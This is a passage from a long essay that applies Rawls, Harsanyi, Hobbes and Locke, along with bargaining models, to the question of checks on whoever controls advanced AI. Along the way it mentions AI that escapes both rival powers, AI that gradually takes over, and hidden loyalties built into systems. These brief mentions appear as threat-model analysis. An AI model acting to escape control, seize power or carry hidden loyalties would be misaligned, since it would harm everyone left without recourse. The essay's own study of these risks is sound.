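Making the controller's prize ten times larger lowers the cut-off only to 0.631, and in a society of millions even that prize would barely affect the average. The burden of the checks and the harm from a bad controller matter more. How large each would be is largely a factual question about institutions and about people with great power, so followers of Harsanyi who agree completely on ethics could still disagree about checks.

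The estimate of *q* should also cover everyone who might inherit the position. Suppose control passes through three people, each with an independent 90% chance of being benign, and one bad controller would permanently leave everyone else with 0. The chance that all three are benign is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is just below the cut-off even though each would have been acceptable alone.

Harsanyi's method handles unreliable checks better than maximin does. Suppose checks fail half the time and, when they fail, leave people no worse off than they would be without checks. With *q* at 0.5, these checks raise the average from 40.6 to 50.3. They improve the average at every value of *q* where reliable checks would, but by less. A utilitarian who wants reliable checks therefore has no reason to reject unreliable ones unless they cost too much or give people false confidence.

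Some people may find both methods too extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak's middle view, in which the worst-off position counts for more than the others but does not decide everything. In a simple version, a person could give a fifth of the weight to the worst outcome and the rest to the average. The cut-off would then rise from 0.745 to about 0.934, so this person would want checks on any controller with less than a 93% chance of being benign.

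If *q* were exactly 1, maximin would favour no checks, because the worst position would then give 80 instead of 60. Rawls would still object, since his principles do not let people exchange equal political liberty for a better life under a kind ruler. Harsanyi rejected this strict priority of liberty. He thought a poor country might need to concentrate power in its government, and perhaps restrict some civil liberties, for its economy to start growing, though he saw no justification for suppressing them completely, as dictatorships of his time did. Someone who thinks concentrated control of AI would bring enormous benefits could argue the same way. Rawls and Harsanyi therefore also disagree about whether enough prosperity can make up for lost liberty, and no estimate of *q* could settle that disagreement.

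### Imagined and real ignorance

Behind the constitutional economists' veil of uncertainty, the calculation depends on each person's real chances. In the example, a contender with probability *p* of becoming the controller expects 100*p* + 80*q*(1 − *p*) without checks. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, this comes to 46, so the contender prefers the guaranteed 60. If *p* is above 0.6, the contender expects more than 60 without checks even if every rival would be a bad controller.

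Rawls and Harsanyi both prevent this front-runner from using its advantage. Rawls worried about what people do when they know their own position. He blamed such knowledge for the social contract in Locke's theory, under which most people could give up their political rights to a small class of propertied men. Similarly, a deal among AI companies might protect the companies from one another and leave everyone else exposed. In the original position, the parties wouldn't know whether they belonged to a company or to the public, so they would have to consider both.

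The thought experiments make the choice fairer but give real contenders less motive to abide by it. Rawls acknowledges that people in everyday life know their situation and can exploit it if they wish. His theory relies on their sense of justice, meaning a normally effective desire to do what just principles require. Learning what the parties would choose may move a front-runner who has this desire, but one who lacks it can ignore the result. By contrast, self-interest alone can lead a contender with a small chance of winning to support checks.

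Rawls tried to reduce this gap by requiring the parties to reject any agreement that they could not sincerely keep once they learned their position. He called the difficulty of keeping an agreement the "strains of commitment". In the example, the person who becomes the controller loses 40 units by accepting checks, while each of the others could lose 60 by accepting an unchecked controller. The largest loss anyone could bear is therefore smaller under an agreement on checks. In practice, however, the person who bears that loss may also be the only one with the power to break the agreement.

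### What people choose in experiments

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would favour the worst-off and would stand by their choice afterwards. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in five online studies. The researchers recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

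Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant alone chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the people in the poorest fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping people who already had the best fields. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn which field was theirs either before or after choosing. The other three group members were bots, though in four of the studies the researchers said the bots were people.

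The table compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. The right-hand column covers only people who had a selfish reason to change their minds later. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping the original choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: basic design | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
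| 2: same design, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3: playable video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4: participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5: principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the informed participants had made that choice, about 72% of those behind the veil would have. Studies 2 and 3 give the most precise estimates, which suggest a much smaller effect than the first study did.

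To test whether choices lasted, the researchers gave everyone a new random field and asked which principle they would want for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off moved to a good field, where the other principle would have paid them more. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Participants who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a poor field showed no such difference, with 29% of the veil group and 33% of the other group keeping their principle. People who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off therefore tended to keep that choice, but the veil did not make people more consistent in general.

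The extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping the principle. About a third of the veil group still dropped it when it stopped serving their interests. A check on AI has to restrain a single controller who may have far more to gain by dropping it.

Participants' attitudes to risk explained little of their behaviour, which suggests that people don't protect the worst-off simply out of excessive caution, as Harsanyi's criticism of maximin implies. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness in a written explanation accounted for 51.2%. Participants wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch avoids that problem. Weidinger and colleagues report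 that her participants gave more priority to the worst-off behind the veil when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves, which caution alone would not explain.

Offering only two principles may have exaggerated support for Rawls. In experiments by Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and a colleague, people favoured mixed principles that set a minimum and then aimed for a high total. Such a preference would support checks that prevent the worst abuses while leaving the controller free to do a great deal of good.

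The 2023 studies tested principles for an AI assistant, not limits on controllers. Participants decided who would receive help with a harvest. None could use the assistant to seize another person's field or to keep control of it for good. Interviewed for PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers asked for tests with other uses of AI and in more regions and cultures. The paper also suggests studying what people choose when one member of the group already owns the AI system, which would be much closer to the position of a leading company.

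## The bargain open to rivals who do not know which of them will win

Real contenders know too much to choose as Rawls's parties do, but they do not know which of them will win. People who face the same gamble can often do better by agreeing beforehand to share the result. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn applied this idea to AI in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), a chapter they first drafted in 2016. They point out that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people would therefore gain from a scheme that works like insurance and shares out some of the winnings.

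Insurance appeals to people because an extra dollar matters less to them the more dollars they have. In their chapter, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this is plausibly true of power too. In their example, most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power. Both options give power over one life on average, so people who prefer the first are avoiding risk. They conclude that everyone should keep a decent degree of control over their own life, for instance through rights that nobody can take away.

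The example is persuasive largely because the one life is your own. The preference would probably be weaker if the sure option were power over one stranger. Someone can also want their own life to be safe first, and then as much power over other people as they can get. The example therefore supports a guaranteed minimum for the losers more strongly than it supports a low limit on the winner's power.

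### Dividing the prize in advance

Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements gives a numerical example of such a bargain. In it, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. If they make no deal, one gains a decisive advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both know this and agree on the odds of each side winning.

Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithm describes this attitude. In base 10, the winner's 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and the loser's single unit has a utility of 0. A rival with probability *p* of winning therefore has an expected utility of

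4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that the rival values exactly as much as the gamble. Its logarithm is 4*p*, so the amount is 10^(4*p*) units. At even odds this is 10², or 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

A gamble with an average payout of about 5,000 is worth only 100 to a rival who thinks in orders of magnitude. Starting from 100 units, a rise to 10,000 multiplies the rival's resources by a hundred and a fall to 1 divides them by a hundred, so the rival finds the fall exactly as bad as the rise is good.

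The same calculation shows how far ahead a rival can be and still want to share. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.70, so a rival with probability *p* of winning prefers half to the gamble when 4*p* is below 3.70, which means *p* is below about 0.92. The other rival's chance is 1 − *p*, so it prefers half when *p* is above about 0.08. Both therefore prefer the even split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92, including when one of them has a 90% chance of taking everything.

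With five equally placed contenders, each has a 20% chance of winning. The gamble is worth 10^0.8, or about 6.3 units, to each of them, while an equal split gives each 2,000. A contender would accept a fifth of the prize even if its chance of winning were 82%. Adding contenders makes the deal better for each of them, but Buchanan and Tullock's account of unanimity implies that it also makes the deal harder to reach.

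### What the result depends on

The logarithm does most of the work. The table compares it with two other ways of valuing resources, keeping the same prizes.

| How a rival values resources | Worth of the gamble at even odds | Highest chance of winning at which half is still better |
|---|---|---|
| By order of magnitude (logarithm) | 100 | 92% |
| By the square root | 2,550 | 70% |
| In proportion to the amount (linear) | 5,000.5 | Just under 50% |

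If both rivals value resources in proportion to the amount, they have nothing to gain from a deal. Suppose one has a 60% chance of winning. It will not accept less than 6,000.4 units, and its rival will not accept less than 4,000.6. Those demands add up to 10,001 units, but they have only 10,000 to divide.

Both rivals can gain from a bargain even if only one of them is cautious. At even odds, a rival with linear values wants at least 5,000.5 units and one with logarithmic values wants at least 100, which leaves nearly 4,900 units to bargain over. They could settle on 7,500 and 2,500. Forethought describes a similar trade between two people who will each have 100 units if the future economy is large and 10 if it is small. Bob, who is cautious, gives Annie 30 units in the good case and receives 8 in the bad one. Annie, who doesn't mind risk, gains on average, and Bob faces less risk. But trades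 like these need unequal terms, and a rule that limits whoever wins has the same terms for everybody.

The size of the prize matters much less than the rivals' tolerance for risk. For a rival with logarithmic values, an even split beats the gamble when *p*, its chance of winning, is below 1 − log 2 / log *R*, where *R* is how many times more the winner gets than the loser. The cut-off is 85% if *R* is 100 and 95% if *R* is a million. Two people who disagree widely about how much advanced AI will be worth could therefore still agree on whether a deal makes sense, but they probably won't agree if they differ on how much risk the rivals will tolerate.

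Forethought's two-power model also assumes that one of the powers wins. If a race had a 30% chance of producing AI that escapes both powers and leaves each with 1 unit, two equal rivals would each have a 35% chance of victory, and the gamble would be worth only about 25 units to each. This shared risk gives them another reason to cooperate, but perhaps through a different agreement. One reader who replied to Forethought's summary wanted the two countries to build a single system together, aligned to "the good". Another preferred that they agree not to build such a system until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely.

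### From sharing resources to limiting power

The deal in the model divides resources, whereas a check limits what somebody may do. Two rulers could each take 5,000 units and face no limits within their own half of the world. Both would have made an excellent bargain without conceding anything to the people they rule.

Forethought gives a reason to prefer two such rulers to one. A single autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone, with no way to leave, while two systems allow comparison and some healthy competition. This helps people most if they can move between the two systems, but an unchecked ruler might not let them.

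Still, the model does imply one kind of check. A share is worth having only if the other side cannot take it back, so two rivals who agree to split resources also need limits on what each can do to the other. (One reader of Forethought's summary doubted that the stronger party would honour such a deal, which is a separate problem.) These limits protect the rivals who sign the deal, but they protect other people only if someone negotiating the deal asks for that.

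The numbers can also describe a check directly. Suppose that, instead of splitting the prize, the rivals agree on limits that would leave the winner with 9,000 units and the loser with 500. The remaining 500 units are simply the cost of the limits. With logarithmic values, a rival accepts this if

3.95*p* + 2.70(1 − *p*) is greater than 4*p*

which holds for any *p* below about 0.98. An even split stops being acceptable at 0.92. A front-runner that would refuse to hand over half the prize may therefore still agree to a limit that leaves it most of the prize and protects it from ruin if it loses. This is the best case for checks that the model offers, and it depends on the checks being cheap for the winner.

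The bargain also depends on the rivals being cautious. A rival with linear values would accept the same limits only if its chance of winning were below one in three. If one of two rivals is bound to win, their chances cannot both be that low.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would be enough to pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year. A winner could then easily afford a generous minimum income for everyone. But if the payments depended only on the controller's generosity, they could end when it changed its mind, so the recipients would also need some limit on the controller's power to stop paying.

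### People who are trying to win

Most people are cautious about large losses, but those competing to build the world's most powerful AI may not be typical. Brennan and Buchanan's point that positions of power attract those who value power most applies to them too. Someone who has already staked a career, a fortune or an army on coming first may tolerate much more risk than the public does, and a few contenders may prefer a small chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half. If so, estimates of risk aversion based on ordinary people's insurance and savings are of little use for predicting which limits contenders would agree to.

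Moral ambition can have the same effect as a taste for gambling. Someone who wants resources for their own comfort soon has enough, but someone who wants to relieve suffering or settle the galaxy can always use more. Forethought notes that impartial values like these may scale closer to linearly with resources. The most morally ambitious contenders could therefore be the least interested in sharing the future.

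Some contenders also believe that their own victory would be best for everyone. The belief has two effects that pull against each other. It makes limits on themselves look like a loss to the whole world, but it also makes a rival's unchecked victory look terrible. As an invented example, a company's leader might value four outcomes like this:

| Outcome | With no checks | With checks on the winner |
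|---|---|---|
| Own company wins | 100 | 90 |
| Rival wins | 0 | 50 |

This leader gives up 10 by accepting checks if the company wins and gains 50 if the rival does, so checks are the better choice unless the company's chance of winning is above 83%. A leader who is confident in their own virtue can therefore still have reason to accept the bargain. But if the leader thinks the rival would evade the checks, so that a win by a checked rival is worth only 5 instead of 50, the cut-off drops to 33%. Contenders who each expect to keep their word, but expect their rivals to break theirs, can then reject limits that all of them would want if the limits worked.

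Overconfidence about winning can also prevent a deal. Forethought assumes that the rivals agree on the odds, but each may think it is more likely to win than the other believes. If they value resources logarithmically, they can still reach a deal when both put their own chances at 90%, because each would demand only about 3,980 of the 10,000 units. At 95%, each would demand about 6,310, which together is more than the total. Rivals who value resources by the square root of the amount would fail to agree even at 75%.

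### Why leaders hold out

The joint gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives as much as the gamble is worth to it. Forethought shows that this gain is largest at even odds and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the laggard would accept | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
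| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal remains possible until the result is certain, but its terms increasingly favor the leader. A leader with a 99% chance of winning demands at least 91% of everything.

Waiting also reduces the gain on average, even though the race might become closer. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and that news over the next six months will move this to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. (If both sides expected the odds to move in one direction, they would already have changed their estimates.) The joint gain is 8,409 units now. In six months it will be 6,016 units if the leader's chance is 90% and 9,353 if it is 70%, an average of about 7,685. The average is lower because the gain falls faster the further the odds are from even, so a ten-point rise in the leader's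 chance lowers the gain by more than a ten-point fall raises it.

This loss falls on the laggard, who therefore wants to sign now, while the leader gains by waiting. If they always split the joint gain equally, a deal today gives the leader 5,789 units and the laggard 4,211. If they wait, the leader will get either 6,989 or 5,308, which is worth about as much as a guaranteed 6,091 if the leader values units logarithmically. The laggard will get either 3,011 or 4,692, worth about 3,759 on the same assumption.

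According to Forethought, the laggard can solve this by compensating the leader for signing early. In the example, it could offer the leader 6,150 units today and keep 3,850, and both would be better off than if they waited. Only offers between about 6,091 and 6,241 would work, a range of 150 units out of 10,000. If both sides are sure they will eventually reach an agreement, they gain little by signing early.

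Delay is risky because the rivals may never agree. If waiting carried even a 4% risk that the talks would collapse for good, the leader in the example would be better off accepting 5,789 today. A front-runner that resists limits is therefore betting that it can still negotiate later, or that it won't need to. Signing now also carries a risk, since people can come to regret a rule they chose before they understood what was at stake.

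Limits on whoever wins are harder to adjust than shares of a prize. Two powers can move from a 50–50 split to 62–38, but they can't easily adjust an outside audit in such small steps. To get a leader to agree, the others would have to offer something else, such as money, technology or weaker limits. Because weaker limits are one of the things they can offer, the limits will tend to weaken as the leader's advantage grows.

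One would expect a close race to make contenders more willing to accept mutual limits, but when no such bargain is available, it can also be a reason to drop existing limits. For example, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which quickly topped a coding leaderboard. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. This doesn't refute the model, because the bargain concerns limits that would apply to either winner. American regulation could slow one contender without restricting its rival, which lowers that contender's chance of winning and gives it nothing in return.

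### How open the race is

The model is only useful if *p* is uncertain, and rankings of AI models offer some evidence that it is for the companies. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines results from coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first in July 2026. At the end of September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that it scored 23 points more than Google's last model outside the lighter Flash range, so a company that looks well behind can return to the front with one release.

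The lead then changed hands twice within about a month. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

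Nobody who watched those months could confidently predict which company will lead in a year, but it is much easier to name the companies that might. An earlier PYMNTS report, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been ahead for most of the year. All three companies that took or shared the lead are American. The rankings therefore support a bargain among a handful of firms much more than the idea that anybody might win.

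Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main evidence that the field is wider than this. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of them. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a public model from one of the closed companies had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

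Other measurements give similar gaps but different trends. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In September, the software nonprofit Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's calculation that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year.

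However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and newer tests suggest that these models are further behind. When Artificial Analysis switched to an index that relies mostly on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so older tests may have made the gap look smaller than it was.

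Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. The version of Kimi K3 that Tom's Hardware describes is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Open weights therefore add other companies and governments to the competition more than they add ordinary people.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a company that meant to seize control would use its best private system. A front-runner could therefore know that it is far ahead while everyone else believes the race is even. Insurers face a similar problem, since the people most eager to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim on it. If a company pushes hard for limits on the winner, its rivals may conclude that it expects to lose, and may then demand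 more in return for signing.

Today's small gaps in capability might also widen if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, a company that is three months ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival can. The same lead would make them eight times as long if capability doubled every month, and 64 times as long if it doubled every half-month. This is why Cotra worries about small leads. Faster progress would also shorten the time for bargaining, because *p* could go from near even to near certain before negotiators finished a draft.

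### Who is ignorant of what

AI companies don't know which of them will lead, and they also don't know whether any company will end up in control. The second uncertainty should make even the strongest company more cautious. In nonplus's rough estimates, company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about a third of the risk of extreme concentration. On those figures, if extreme concentration occurred, a company with an even chance of beating the rest of the industry would have about a one in six chance of controlling the future without a government. Its chief executive would have a smaller chance, since companies can replace their leaders.

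A chief executive might share power with a head of state, so one in six is probably too low. But company leaders who are confident about the AI race have reason to be less confident about what comes after it, when a government could take over what they have built.

The US government does not need to guess which of the three leading companies will win, because all of them operate under its laws. It is mostly uncertain about China and about who will hold office when someone wins. If any contender can already see its own advantage, it is probably the US government, which would make it the hardest to recruit to a bargain based on uncertainty. The best argument for getting a sitting president to accept limits is that the next president may belong to the other party.

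Neither kind of ignorance applies to most people, because they know that they will not control advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues concede that advanced AI is less likely to be developed in some places than in others, and somebody who lives far from any contender can be fairly sure that the controller will be a foreigner. Such a person has nothing to lose by limiting the winner, and can see this without a veil of ignorance, but has little to offer the contenders in exchange.

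Ordinary people don't know how the eventual controller would treat them, and their uncertainty also varies. A citizen of a leading country may expect a controller who shares their language and interests, and a loyal supporter of the governing party may expect favorable treatment. For such people, the chance that "our side" wins matters in the same way that *p* matters for a contender, and they may oppose checks for the same reasons a front-runner does. But they take a further risk, because a controller who no longer needs supporters has less reason to look after them.

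### Whether upheaval hides everyone's future

Radical change might create a veil of ignorance by itself, whoever wins. The more AI transforms the world, the less people can predict their future position from their present one. Skills that pay well today could become worthless, and countries that dominate today could decline, as others have before them. On this view, people who expect enormous change should assume they could end up almost anywhere in society, and should want institutions that would be tolerable from any position. This would apply to engineers, investors and politicians as well as the poor.

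This reasoning does apply to some people outside the contest among companies. A well-paid lawyer has no chance of controlling AI but could easily lose their income to it, and so might support a safety net that did not appeal to them ten years ago. The difficulty is that "I don't know where I will end up" does not imply "I am equally likely to end up anywhere", because a person can be very unsure about the future and still have better prospects than their neighbour.

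Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways in which fortunes could be reshuffled. One resembles a lottery in which people who start with more hold more tickets. In the other, everybody's name goes into an urn, and each person draws a name and takes that person's place. Only the urn puts people behind anything like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Under the lottery, the rich and powerful face more risk than before but keep their advantage on average, so they have a reason to insure themselves but much less reason to want equality.

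AI seems more likely to resemble the lottery. The chapter points out that capital income is less equally distributed than wage income, and that AI that replaces human labour could shift income from wages to capital. People who own shares in AI companies, chips or land would then gain from the change that is supposed to make everyone uncertain. Diversification would protect them further, though some would still lose everything on bad investments.

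It is also unclear whose positions a person should imagine being randomly assigned. An American who might become any citizen of their own country can expect a comfortable life. If they might become any human alive, they should expect to be much poorer, and if they might become any human who has ever lived, poorer still. Uncertainty about AI does not determine which group is right, so two people who expect equal amounts of change can disagree about how much protection to demand.

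The more serious gap in this case for limiting a controller is that most of the reasoning concerns ordinary fortunes. It gives people reasons to want a minimum income, and perhaps to want strong countries to treat weak ones decently, but they could have both and still live under a controller nobody can remove. Upheaval gives people a reason to want checks on power only if they also think an unchecked controller might take the minimum income away. The leaders of AI companies have the least reason to expect chance to decide their place, because they are causing the upheaval and can prepare for it.

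## When people might prefer concentrated control, or no early rules

The case for checks depends on the assumption that people who do not know who will control advanced AI fear the controller most. They might be more afraid of a war between rivals, or of an accident during a race to build AI, and want one party to have enough power to prevent either. They might also think that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules.

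### Authorising a ruler in advance

The best-known argument for unlimited power is in *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, towards the end of England's civil wars. Hobbes reasoned that people with no common power over them cannot trust one another's promises, so each has to rely on their own strength and try to weaken their neighbours first. In his view, they can escape only by giving all their power to one person or assembly, the sovereign. They promise one another to obey whomever the majority chooses and to treat the sovereign's acts as their own.

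People make this promise before they know who will rule, so Hobbes's argument is also *ex ante*. It assumes much the same ignorance as the case for checks but reaches the opposite conclusion.

In Hobbes's account, the sovereign promises nothing in return. If a ruler accepted conditions and a subject accused him of breaking them, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, and the two sides would go back to fighting. Hobbes thought divided power was just as dangerous, and blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons each held a part of it. He also thought that whoever can limit a ruler has the greater power and is the real sovereign. On this view, a board that can overrule the head of an AI project is itself the controller.

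Hobbes expected people to object that an unlimited ruler could treat them badly. He replied that the worst any government does to its people as a whole is barely noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. He added that rulers gain nothing by ruining their subjects, because a king whose subjects are poor or weak cannot be rich or secure.

This claim about a ruler's interests may not hold with advanced AI, because a controller whose machines did the fighting and the work would lose little if the population became poor or weak. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a regime with automated security could also take a larger share of what the country produces. Bad government might still be better than civil war, but a controller of advanced AI might lack the reason that Hobbes's rulers had to avoid the worst abuses.

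### Power to stop a catastrophe

Few people now want an absolute monarch, but a race to build advanced AI could recreate the situation Hobbes feared. Bostrom and colleagues say developers desperate to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests of their control methods, or reject methods that make their systems perform worse. They also imagine that advanced AI could lead to a cheap, easily built weapon capable of destroying humanity. Containing it could take unprecedented surveillance and cooperation.

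They therefore propose a goal called conditional stabilization. If rivalry would end in catastrophe without drastic measures, somebody should be able to take those measures in time. This might mean suppressing dangerous knowledge, monitoring the whole world closely, or establishing a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. They suggest it could be worth developing AI in a way that gives somebody a decisive advantage to use for this purpose if necessary.

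Someone who doesn't know who will win could find concentrated control attractive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, and that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everybody. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of mistaking a catastrophic system for a safe one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

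Much then depends on who decides whether there is an emergency. Hobbes left this to the sovereign, as the judge of what peace requires. A controller of AI with the same authority might never declare the emergency over. Hobbes also observed that assemblies in great danger appoint temporary dictators, and that these dictators had taken power from assemblies more often than regents had taken it from infant kings. He used this to argue for monarchy, but it is also a reason to be wary of emergency powers over AI.

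### Locke's objection

John Locke agreed with Hobbes that people need a common judge to settle their disputes, but he denied that an absolute ruler gives them one. Two subjects who quarrel can go to the ruler's courts, but a subject who quarrels with the ruler has nobody to appeal to. Ruler and subject are therefore still in the condition that government was supposed to end.

Locke thought it much worse to face one man who commands a hundred thousand soldiers than a hundred thousand separate men, because commanding an army doesn't improve a man's intentions. He compared people who seek safety under an absolute ruler to people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but are content to be eaten by lions. Giving one party a decisive advantage to end an AI race could be a similar mistake.

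Locke accepted that some powers have to be very strong. An army needs absolute obedience to survive, so an officer may order a soldier to march up to a cannon. But even a general may not take a farthing of that soldier's money, because that has nothing to do with defence. Conditional stabilization also needs a strong power for one purpose, and by the same reasoning that power can have limits. People could give somebody the power to shut down any datacentre that trains a forbidden system, but not the power to decide who may publish a newspaper.

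Hobbes would reply that whoever enforces those limits is the true sovereign, but the power to block an action is different from the power to command one. A court that can strike down a government's order usually has no troops of its own, and many countries have divided power this way for generations without civil war. A better objection to divided control is that it causes delay, which is why Buchanan and Tullock's model recommends requiring fewer approvals when waiting is harmful.

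Locke's own remedy is also weaker in the case of AI. He thought people could take power back from rulers who betrayed their trust, which assumes the people are strong enough to do it. A controller with automated forces might make sure they are too weak. Locke's conclusion therefore requires limits that work before anybody has such forces.

### One project or several

The dispute over concentrated control is often about whether to merge AI developers into one project, perhaps under a government. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalisation would give the government control of the technology, but it would not by itself limit how the government could use it.

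*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives a safety argument for a central project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to make such a system do what people intend. A central project could invest heavily in measuring that difficulty, and stop if it was not on track to solve the problem in time. A company that stopped alone might just lose its place to a rival.

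Much of this benefit disappears if the single project results from a race. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the strategy that seems best to people who expect a single winner. They try to win, give up only as much safety as winning requires, and hope that their safety research along the way is enough. But they cannot see exactly how far ahead their rivals are, so they have to guess how much safety they can keep without losing.

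Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. A merger would end competition between Western companies, but teams inside the merged project could still race each other, and regulation might restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

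A merger of Western AI projects would have an unclear effect on the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment, but China might respond with a merger of its own or try harder to steal the American system. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

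The effect on power is easier to predict. Rival developers have the expertise to notice hidden loyalties that a competitor has built into its system, and a reason to expose them. They also compete to sell their best systems, which spreads access to advanced AI, and they cannot easily stop selling because they have to compete to survive. A single project could promise to share its systems and submit to oversight, but it might break those promises once it had enormous power.

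Forethought says its conclusion could change in favor of a merger if, for example, only a central project could protect its systems from theft, regulators proved unable to restrain racing, or China did not speed up in response. The authors also estimate the chance of disaster from AI that does not do what people intend at under 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought a merger would greatly reduce it, could accept all their claims about power and still want the merger.

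Some people think a responsible leader should avoid checks because slowing down could let a worse rival win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that winning would not make the winner safe. Even if developers learn to make AI obedient, people could misuse it, smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, and AI could gradually take over. A country that cut corners to win would still face these dangers.

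Some checks may also slow development very little. In 2026, leading American developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a column that warns about falling behind China, called this the right first step because it sets safety standards without halting development.

### Adding up the risks

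An invented example shows how the number of developers and the presence of checks affect the total risk of catastrophe or abuse. Catastrophe means a war, an accident or a loss of control over AI that destroys most of what people value. Abuse means that whoever controls the AI seizes lasting power over everyone else. If catastrophe has probability *c*, abuse has probability *a*, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*).

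| Arrangement | Catastrophe | Abuse | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers without checks | 12% | 4% | 15.5% |
| Several developers with checks | 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| One project without checks | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| One project with checks | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |

Someone who considered only catastrophe would prefer one unchecked project to several checked developers, because the risk is 4% instead of 10%. Counting abuse as well makes the unchecked project worse, with a combined risk of 13.6%. A single checked project has the lowest combined risk, even though the checks slow its response to emergencies and so raise its risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

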